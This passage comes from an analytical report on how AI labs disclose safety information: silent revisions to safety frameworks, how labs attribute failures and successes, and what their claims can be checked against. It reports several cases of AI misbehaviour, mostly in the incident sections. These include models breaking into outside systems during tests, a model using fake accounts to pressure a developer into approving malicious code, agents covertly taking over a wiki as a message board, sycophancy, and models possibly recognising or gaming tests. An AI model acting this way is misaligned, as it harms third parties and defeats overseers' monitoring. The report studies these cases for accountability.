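Anthropic published more than 14,000 words announcing and explaining version 3.0 of its framework, released in February 2026, but Zhu still classed 58 of the 86 material changes as silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic did explain the most important change at length. It had removed its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Readers were more likely to miss smaller changes, such as moving commitments on security audits into a separate compliance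 document.

Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates. The rank correlation was −0.58, compared with −0.24 for the number of words. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which with only eight pairs requires a correlation of about 0.74 in either direction. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 and Microsoft's account of its 2026 revision each had six items and fewer than 400 words, but their strict rates were 0.48 and 0.86, so what a developer puts in each item matters too.

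Redlines give the most complete account of a revision because they show every edit. Of the twelve developers, only Anthropic publishes them. It did so for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's list, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu assigns redlined revisions a rate of zero by definition, and tested this by tracing the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full. The redline showed all five material changes. Someone who read only the changelog and the version history would have missed two of them on the strict measure.

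But a redline doesn't show which edits matter. In this one, six of the 15 marked passages were editorial changes, such as a new version number or date. Anthropic also didn't explain whether two of the five material changes weakened or strengthened its commitments. A redline would be most useful to readers with a short list of the material changes and the direction of each.

A developer can also avoid explaining a change by replacing a file without changing its version number. Meta did this with version 1.1 of its framework. In February 2025, the file covered models that matched or exceeded the abilities of the most advanced ones, but by April its replacement covered only models that exceeded them.

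### Carelessness or a wish to look good?

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warning signs. In a large organisation, each group sees only its own part of the work, so nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have built up. In an AI lab, the security team might delete a clause while tidying its section, and the person writing the changelog might never hear about it. Structural secrecy would make changelogs incomplete, but it doesn't explain why they would omit weakenings more often than strengthenings.

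The second explanation is decoupling. An organisation that adopts a framework partly for show has a reason to advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. Zhu argues that the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits this explanation better, but does not conclude that anyone meant to mislead. The people who write changelogs may be proud of the new measures they worked on. Zhu studied only public text, so the results can't show whether a lab's practice differs from its promises.

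The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the 70% and 52% figures suggest. The codes do not record how important a change is, and a developer that lists only its "key changes" will leave out minor ones. If the weakenings in these frameworks were more often minor, such as a word dropped from a list, even impartial writers would leave them out of changelogs more often.

The rule for mixed changes could also widen the gap. Suppose a developer decides to test for more risks but less often, and announces only the wider testing. Zhu's rules count this as a weakening, because part of the commitment became weaker, and as partially announced, because the developer described only the other part. The developer did leave out the bad news, but it also announced a real improvement, which the comparison does not count as an improvement.

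### How reliable are the codes?

A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Zhu, who had written the codebook and knew the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases and was the only human coder. Further runs of the same model gave different codes from Zhu's for 249 of the 710 commitments, and Zhu rechecked all of these. After this, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu recoded changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate is therefore more dependable than the lenient rate.

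Zhu then gave two other Claude models a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, which is below the customary minimum even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction, so it is the result that most needs to be checked by independent human coders. Zhu has published the codebook and the coded passages, which would make such a check fairly easy.

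Claude also graded documents from Anthropic, its own developer, and these account for 165 of the 392 changes. The results show no obvious favouritism. Anthropic's strict rate across its two traced revisions was 62%, compared with 66% for the other developers combined.

Some labels are debatable. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". It changed this to acceleration "from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu labels this a weakening because DeepMind removed the number. Under Zhu's rules, however, anything after "e.g." is only an example, so removing it should not count by itself. The label is still defensible because the old threshold applied if a model "can or has been used" to speed up progress in this way, and the new one applies only if it "has been used".

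The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If a developer weakens three promises about security testing and announces only one, the strict rate is two thirds. A coder who treats the three as a single commitment might record one announced change and a rate of zero. Zhu repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Researchers comparing labs therefore have to divide all the frameworks the same way.

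It is also unclear whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody seems to have calculated the same rate for another industry. The closest comparison is Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), which found that notice varied widely across 14 policy updates by YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. Facebook told users more than two months ahead, by email and in the app, that it would use their conversations with AI to personalise advertisements, while LinkedIn gave American users no notice of a policy change about using their data to train AI. The study recorded when and how companies notified users but did not check whether the notices covered every change, and 14 selected examples are too few to estimate a rate.

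### Who else is watching?

No developer appears to have publicly responded to the study. Zhu has promised to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong and to list the corrections in a public file.

Other groups track the same documents without calculating a rate. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on its website AI Policy Watchtower. The Midas Project (2025) also reported that most of the sixteen companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to adopt safety policies had not fully done so by February 2025. ConductAtlas (2026) compares saved copies of company web pages. In September 2026 it flagged a change to the page for another OpenAI framework, but the only differences were technical, including the removal of the word "Loading", so someone still has to decide which of the edits that software finds affect a commitment.

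The next revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would be a good test. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A complete change log would show readers whether the new version keeps that requirement.

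## Do labs credit themselves for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones?

Labs explain their results as well as report them, and an explanation can make a lab look good even when the result is bad. Attribution theory, which builds on a 1958 book by the psychologist Fritz Heider, is about how people explain events. People tend to credit their successes to their own ability and effort, and to blame their failures on circumstances or bad luck. Accounting researchers look for the same pattern, called attribution bias, in company reports.

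### Coding an explanation

The coder looks for causal statements, which link an outcome to a cause. For each one, the coder records whether the outcome was good or bad, what cause the company gave, and whether that cause was inside or outside the company. Aerts and Tarca, in *Do Attributes of Management's Explanations of Financial Performance Matter for Analysts?*, reproduce a coding sheet for this. Some researchers also record whether the company could have controlled the cause. For example, a power cut is an outside cause, but a company could have bought a backup generator.

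The answers sort explanations into a few types:

- Claiming credit: the company attributes a good result to its own actions. The claim is stronger if the company adds that it succeeded in difficult conditions.
- Excuse: the company attributes a bad result to something outside it, such as a weak economy.
- Justification: the company accepts the bad result but says it served a purpose. Aerts and Tarca give the example of research costs that rose because the company wanted to launch new products sooner. Anthropic's remark that missing its evaluation deadline had led to better evaluations is also a justification.
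- Denial of causation: the company mentions its own efforts to imply that the bad result wasn't its fault, as in "Despite increased efforts of sales staff, sales declined".
- Admission: the company attributes a bad result to its own actions.

Aerts and Tarca measure the two halves of the bias separately:

Credit score = good outcomes with inside causes − good outcomes with outside causes

Blame score = bad outcomes with outside causes − bad outcomes with inside causes

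If a company's report attributes eight improvements to the company and two to outside causes, its credit score is 8 − 2 = 6. If it attributes two declines to outside causes and four to the company, its blame score is 2 − 4 = −2. This company takes credit for most of the improvements but also accepts responsibility for most of the declines.

### What accounting researchers have found

Walter Aerts studied the directors' reports of 50 Belgian companies in 1994. According to Merkl-Davies and Brennan, the companies claimed credit for success and blamed failure on factors outside their control. They also explained good results in plain terms of cause and effect, but tended to explain bad ones in accounting terms. For example, "profit fell because margins narrowed" is true but doesn't explain why margins narrowed. A lab could do the same by writing that its overall safety score fell because its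 scores in two categories fell.

In *Self-serving tendencies in retrospective reasoning in accounting narratives*, Aerts suggested that companies might credit themselves for success and blame outside causes for failure without trying to manage impressions. People usually expect their actions to succeed, so they attribute success to what they did and look for something that got in the way when they fail. Aerts reasoned that if the motive is to look good, listed companies, which have investors to impress, should show more of this bias than private ones.

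The published 2005 study covered 167 Belgian companies. Listed companies gave more explanations than unlisted ones for both good and bad results, and the amount of bias depended on the setting and on what the company was explaining. Ramassa and colleagues take the results to suggest that falling performance, but not rising performance, is a sign of impression management among listed companies. This somewhat supports the idea that companies want to look good, though listed companies also have more readers asking for explanations.

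Mark Clatworthy and Michael Jones compared the chairmen's statements of 100 British companies in 2003. Companies claimed credit for good news and blamed the outside environment for bad news whether their results were improving or declining, so this pattern is a poor way to identify weak performers.

Aerts and Tarca found weaker evidence of self-serving explanations. They studied 173 companies from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia in 2003, which on average explained 9.5 good outcomes and 6.5 bad ones. The average credit score was 4.95, so companies did claim a lot of credit. But the average blame score was −0.94, which means they attributed bad results to themselves slightly more often than to outside causes. Only the British companies had a positive average blame score, 0.51, and the American average was −2.26. Aerts and Tarca connect the differences between countries to the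 risk of lawsuits and regulatory action, which gives companies a reason to make fewer excuses.

Companies also explain more when they have disappointed investors. In *Management's performance justification and failure to meet earnings thresholds*, Zhang and Aerts studied ten years of reports by listed American companies. Those that missed earnings thresholds (making a profit, improving on the previous year and meeting analysts' forecasts) used more causal language about their earnings. They justified their performance more when few or no analysts followed them, which left fewer experts to challenge the explanation.

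However, a report with more causal language isn't necessarily more biased. Merkl-Davies and colleagues studied 93 British chairmen's statements and also found more words about causes after bad results, but they interpreted this as managers making sense of the results afterwards. *Self-serving bias in annual report narratives* found more self-serving explanations during an economic crisis. Managers may have used the crisis as an excuse, but outside causes also do more damage in a crisis, so more of these explanations were probably true.

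### Do readers believe the explanations?

Some excuses give readers useful information. Among 116 companies that at least two analysts followed, Aerts and Tarca found that analysts' forecasts differed less from each other when companies gave defensive explanations more often. Claims of credit made no significant difference, perhaps because analysts ignored them. Investors in Chinese initial public offerings seem to have taken such claims more seriously. Aerts and Cheng (2012) found that companies that claimed more credit sold their shares at higher valuations, while those that made more excuses tended to get lower ones.

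Readers also care whether an excuse is believable. In an experiment with 124 analysts, Jan Barton and Molly Mercer found that blaming poor performance on a plausible outside cause led to higher earnings forecasts, while blaming an implausible one led to lower forecasts than giving no explanation.

Accepting blame can also benefit a company. Fiona Lee and colleagues examined 294 annual reports and found that companies that attributed bad events to causes within their control had higher share prices a year later. Seeming in control may have helped these companies, or they may have been better managed. Either way, a company can have a selfish reason to admit a mistake, so researchers should not treat every admission as evidence of candour.

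### Layoffs, accidents and child labour

Financial results have many causes, so excuses for them are hard to check. Social reports sometimes concern a single decision or event whose causes are better known. Emmanuelle Nègre and colleagues (2017) studied press releases in which French listed companies announced job cuts. Some companies were responding to trouble, and others were restructuring before it arose. Ramassa and colleagues report that both groups systematically blamed forces outside their control. This is stronger evidence of bias than a count of excuses, because the companies gave the same explanation whether or not it fitted their situation.

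Li and Haque (2019) examined what Taiwanese companies said and published about safety incidents that affected their workers, and found that the companies used hedged language to obscure who was responsible. A coder who reads a sentence such as "procedures may not have been fully followed" can't tell whether a worker ignored the procedures or a manager never explained them, and so can't assign the cause to anyone.

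Perkiss and colleagues (2021) studied Nestlé's sustainability disclosures after allegations of child labour and unsustainable farming. Nestlé played down the problems, blamed the circumstances in which they arose, and promised vague future initiatives. Poverty in farming regions, for instance, is a real outside cause of child labour. But a company chooses its suppliers and the prices it pays them, so knowing that there was an outside cause doesn't tell us how much the company could have done.

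### How AI companies have explained failures

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because other tests and users' reactions looked good. It wrote that "this was the wrong call". The explanation is mainly an admission because OpenAI chose to train on the ratings, though a researcher coding the post could treat them as an outside cause.

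Two weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's instructions on the social network X. It did not say who made the change, but it promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. Under Aerts and Tarca's rules, an employee is an inside cause, so the statement counts as an admission. It also resembles an excuse, because it separates the company from a person who broke its rules, though xAI conceded that its review process had failed to prevent the change.

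In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which made the chatbot itself sound too easily led. Three days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones, and xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. A researcher needs a rule for choosing between successive explanations, and the latest detailed one is usually the best choice.

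In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such incidents (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Anthropic blamed a containment failure, but also acknowledged that Claude's actions "fall short of ideal behavior" (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*).

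OpenAI called its case a "significant security incident". That phrase describes how serious the incident was but not what caused it, so it can't be coded as an attribution. According to Horne, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, while Anthropic's environment had not been properly sealed. Coders therefore have to decide whether a company's own model counts as an inside or an outside cause, a problem accounting researchers never had. A codebook should normally count the model as an inside cause because the lab trains it and decides where to run it, even though talk of "rogue" models can make them sound like outsiders.

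The table gives codes for these explanations and for two claims of credit from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. It illustrates the method and is not a finding about the industry.

| Company and outcome | Stated cause | Inside or outside? | Controllable? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: ChatGPT became sycophantic | New training signal and a poor launch decision | Inside | Yes | Admission |
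| xAI, May 2025: Grok raised "white genocide" unprompted | Unauthorised change to its instructions | Inside | Partly | Admission, with elements of an excuse |
| xAI, July 2025: Grok posted antisemitic messages | Faulty code, which exposed the bot to extremist posts | Both | Yes | Admission and excuse |
| Anthropic, 2026: models broke into three organisations' systems | Containment failure | Inside | Yes | Admission |
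| OpenAI, 2025: GPT-5 was less sycophantic | Training against sycophancy | Inside | Yes | Credit |
| OpenAI, 2025: an everyday GPT-5 model handled some illicit requests better | New safety training method | Inside | Yes | Credit |

All four explanations of failures include an inside cause, and only one also includes an outside cause. The blame score is therefore 1 − 4 = −3, whereas attribution bias would produce a positive score. But these are famous incidents that the companies could hardly have blamed on anyone else. Companies are also more likely to publish a detailed explanation once they have found a cause they can fix.

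Blaming a fixable cause can also make a lab look better. If a lab blames a bad update or an unsealed test environment, readers may conclude that the problem ended when the lab corrected it. They would worry more if the lab wrote that it did not know how to make its models behave reliably. For AI incidents, a coder should therefore also record whether the stated cause is a one-off or could lead to other failures. xAI blamed itself for the July incident, but it also insisted that the language model was not at fault, which makes the incident look like a one-off.

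### Taking credit for safer models

OpenAI explained both a bad result and a good one on sycophancy within four months, which allows a rare comparison. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, it said it had scored the model's answers for sycophancy and trained the model on those scores. In early measurements, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest version of GPT-4o. OpenAI credited its training for this improvement, but it had also blamed its training for the earlier failure, so the pair shows no sign of attribution bias.

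Another part of the same card is less balanced. In the passage on prohibited content, OpenAI credited the significant improvements to its "safe completions" training, which teaches a model to be as helpful as it safely can instead of simply complying or refusing. It attributed some declines to noise, and it used softer language for the two significant ones without explaining why either had happened.

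OpenAI's explanations may all be correct. Noise is a reasonable explanation for small declines, and safe completions could plausibly help with ambiguous requests, where scores improved. But the new method might also have caused one of the significant declines. A coder who records only stated causes would miss that OpenAI explained the gains and left this decline unexplained, so the codebook needs a category for results without a stated cause.

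### When the outside cause is real

A lab that blames an outside cause for a bad result may be right. If a model's score falls because a benchmark's creator corrected some wrong answers, the lab should say so. But a coder who reads only the lab's explanation can't tell whether it is honest or evasive.

One way to look for bias is to compare how often a lab gives internal causes for good and bad outcomes. Suppose a lab explains 20 improvements and 20 declines, and gives internal causes for 18 of the improvements but only 6 of the declines. That is 90% of the improvements and 30% of the declines, a gap of 60 percentage points. Even an unbiased lab would probably show some gap. It tries to raise its safety scores, so its own work should cause more of the improvements than of the declines.

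A fairer test would use causes that can either raise or lower results. Noise raises scores about as often as it lowers them, so a lab that attributes small declines to noise should do the same for small improvements. A lab should also mention an easier test that raised a model's score as readily as a harder one that lowered it. A researcher could count how often a lab uses each explanation for improvements and for declines.

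An independent investigation can find causes that the lab left out. Anthropic reviewed the test incidents with Irregular, an outside security company, which is better than relying on its own staff alone. But an investigator who can publish a different conclusion is a stronger check than a partner in a joint review. Outsiders can also agree with a lab about a result but disagree about its cause. METR, for example, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but attributed this mainly to their limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

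## What can a lab's safety claims be checked against?

A glowing safety report is misleading only if the lab is less safe than it claims. Readability scores, tone scores and silent revision rates measure only the text, so to show that a report is misleading, a researcher also needs a criterion measure, meaning an independent measure of the lab's actual performance. Cho, Roberts and Patten could link optimistic language to poor environmental performance only because a rating firm had counted each company's environmental concerns.

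The criterion has to reflect the performance the report describes, and it can't come from the report itself. If a researcher grades labs on what their system cards contain and then finds that labs with better grades publish fuller cards, the result is circular.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Researchers who study American companies often use the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A plant has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles a large enough amount of a listed chemical. For most of these chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the plant makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses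 the chemical in other ways. The list covers roughly 800 chemicals, and around 21,000 plants report each year.

The register leaves out small plants, plants abroad and carbon dioxide. It also records releases in pounds, so a researcher who adds up a company's releases counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. The EPA publishes toxicity weights that reduce this problem.

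Companies supply the figures themselves and may estimate them instead of measuring. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large falls that companies had reported. They also tested the figures against Benford's law, a pattern in many kinds of natural data in which about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that some plants had guessed.

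So the inventory is not fully independent of the companies either. It is still a much better criterion than a sustainability report, because the law specifies what every plant must count and a company can face penalties for false figures.

### Ratings that disagree

Many researchers instead use commercial ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance. These cover far more than chemicals, but the raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent raters, including KLD, the firm whose data Cho had used. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from the two largest agencies correlate almost perfectly. The ESG raters agreed more on environmental performance (an average correlation of 0.53) than on governance (0.30).

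Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Measurement accounted for 56% of it, as when one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Scope accounted for 38%, as when one rater includes lobbying and another ignores it. Weights, meaning how much each risk matters to a rater, accounted for only 6%. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) adds that ESG has no single measurable outcome, unlike credit, where a borrower either repays a loan or doesn't.

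The measure that disclosures are checked against can reverse a finding. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Cho, Guidry, Hageman and Patten, 2012) found that worse environmental performers in sensitive industries disclosed more about the environment and also had better environmental reputations. A researcher who judged these companies' performance by their reputations would conclude that fuller disclosure is a sign of good performance, even though the companies that disclosed more performed worse.

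A noisy criterion can also hide a real link. If its errors are random, then:

Observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between the criterion and real performance

Suppose the true correlation between optimistic language and performance is −0.30. If a researcher measures performance by a criterion that correlates at 0.7 with real performance, they would expect to see a correlation of only −0.21. A correlation of −0.30 is statistically significant with 44 companies, but a correlation of −0.21 is significant only with at least 88. Environmental researchers can find 88 companies, but Zhu found only twelve AI developers with a safety framework.

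Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores, though noisy, contain a signal, especially about stock returns. They oppose making all raters use one standard method, because this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could learn to manipulate.

### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes test models themselves, so their results do not come from a lab's own account. But they usually need the lab's cooperation to test a model before release, and they examine only some risks.

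In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The test is therefore better evidence about the model than about the product customers use.

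Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been able to tell that they were in a test, in which case their good results may not predict how they behave elsewhere. A researcher who checks a lab's safety claims against such results has to decide which explanation to believe, and can't do so from the scores alone.

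### Incident records

Incidents are harder to dismiss as artificial, but somebody has to find and report them, and a search can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the scan behind the company's July report of three break-ins missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap only when they assembled files for METR in August, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

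Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search was thorough by ordinary standards, though the reviewer was Anthropic's own model. A lab that had not searched would have had no incidents to disclose and would have looked safer.

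Labs also control when the public hears about incidents they discover. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it as a message board.

Raw incident counts are a poor check on a lab's safety claims. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same partner had built with the same faulty set-up, so they are closer to one failure than to four. Researchers would do better to compare incidents that outsiders discovered with how the lab had previously described the relevant safeguard.

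### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes labs easy to compare. But a higher score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this by combining models' results on general benchmarks into a single capability score and calculating how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it.

Scores on many safety tests, including those of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, closely followed model capability. A lab could improve these scores just by building a more capable model. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) were less closely linked to capability. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

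Benchmark scores used to check safety claims may need correcting for a model's general capability. If a lab's safety score rises from 70 to 80, but models as capable as the new one typically score 79, only one of the ten points is left for safety work to explain.

Ren and colleagues studied much weaker models than today's, and the correlations they found may no longer hold. Since then, the concern has shifted to whether labs train models to do well on the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks reflect better behaviour or a model that has learned to game them. Comparing models of equal capability does not solve that problem. Tests that the developer has never seen would help more, provided the model does not recognise them as tests.

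### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to an ESG rating for AI. In the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers worked from public material and a voluntary company survey. Some of this material, such as news reports, was independent of the companies, but much of it was their own. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a lab can raise its grade by publishing more. Using the index to test whether labs that disclose more are safer would therefore be partly circular, as would using the transparency scores discussed earlier.

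Leaving out the information-sharing grades doesn't remove the problem. On the index's own scale for converting letters to numbers, the other five areas average 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, which leaves the top four in the same order. Across all nine companies, the correlation between the information-sharing grade and that average is about 0.98. Companies that share more information may really be safer, but reviewers also can't give credit for safeguards they don't know about, and their general opinion of a company may affect all its grades. Berg describes such a halo effect among ESG analysts.

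The 2026 AI Safety Index grades are useful mainly as informed opinion about what companies have promised and disclosed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

### What METR found in the confidential evidence

An outsider who can read a lab's confidential evidence can compare it directly with the public account. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gave Anthropic credit for the candour of its August 2026 report, presuming that the company had not silently left out the worst. METR could test part of that presumption.

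Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The public version of that argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), claims among other things that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally but that the company has failed to notice. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

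METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, though mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the report will become less reassuring as models become more capable, even if its statements remain true.

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No measure of tone or readability could have found this gap. The omission does not show that Anthropic was trying to look better, since describing what the monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But the public version still gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

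The comparison is limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they compared two texts by Anthropic and did not examine the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and drew on extensive data besides the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public and private reports differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's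 research. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

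Earlier reviews were mixed. In March 2026, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the company had generally represented the evidence clearly. But when METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

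Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a building that hosts some lab staff. These ties are a reason to want a second reviewer, though they are less likely to explain METR's criticisms of a lab than its agreement with one.

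### Can anyone measure the risk of losing control?

Even a fully independent reviewer needs something to measure, and Cotra, who works with METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more dangerous, so it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Companies' claims are also too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

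Cotra concludes that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Outside investigators should first act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. They should also publish as much of their evidence as possible, so readers can judge the conclusions themselves. Publication would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the labs, bring in scientists who have no stake in faster progress, and let labs copy each other's safety methods.

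METR's latest work shows how difficult this is. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid. Publishing more of the evidence might not have settled the matter either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

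Cotra's argument applies most strongly to broad claims, such as "the risk of catastrophe is low". Narrower claims are easier to test. A reviewer with the right records can establish whether a filter was switched on or how many conversations a monitor covered, without a theory of how AI might escape human control. For now, researchers have the best chance of finding a criterion for these narrower claims.

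### Environmental claims

AI companies also make claims about their environmental impact, which can be measured in ordinary physical units. *AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026) compares their environmental policies with scientists' research on the actual impact of AI systems to find discrepancies that amount to greenwashing. Potasznik uses the term "Press Release Ethics" for commitments that may be mainly for show, and notes that companies only sometimes publish figures for their own energy use, water use and pollution alongside their promises.

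A company's claims are simple to check when there are figures to compare them with. Google aims to reach net-zero emissions by 2030, but in 2024 it reported that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019. Readers can see from these figures that the company was moving away from its goal, without having to judge the tone of the promise.

Even a company's emissions figure depends on the accounting method. Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The location-based method puts its emissions at 40,000 tonnes. If the company buys renewable energy certificates for all of that electricity, the market-based method puts them at zero. A researcher checking whether the company met its own target should use the method named in the target, but one who wants to know what the local power stations emitted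 needs the location-based figure.

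## Which features of a disclosure go with real safety practice?

Most readers never see a lab's confidential records, so they have to judge its safety from what it publishes. Readable prose and a sober tone are poor guides, partly because a careless lab can easily imitate them. Features that are hard to imitate would be better guides.

### Costly signals

Economists call such a feature a costly signal, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work. A signal works only if it costs bad performers more than good ones, by enough that bad performers do better without it, so expense alone is not enough.

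Suppose customers can't tell a careful lab from a careless one, and either lab would gain $10 million in sales if customers believed it was safe. A 200-page safety report costs either lab $3 million to produce. Both labs have a reason to publish one, so customers can't tell whether a lab is careful just because it has published a report.

Now suppose a lab can invite an outside tester who will publish whatever they find. This takes $2 million of staff time. A published report of a serious flaw would cost the lab $15 million, and the tester has a 10% chance of finding one at the careful lab and an 80% chance at the careless lab. The expected gains are:

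Careful lab: 10 − 2 − (0.1 × 15) = $6.5 million

Careless lab: 10 − 2 − (0.8 × 15) = −$4 million

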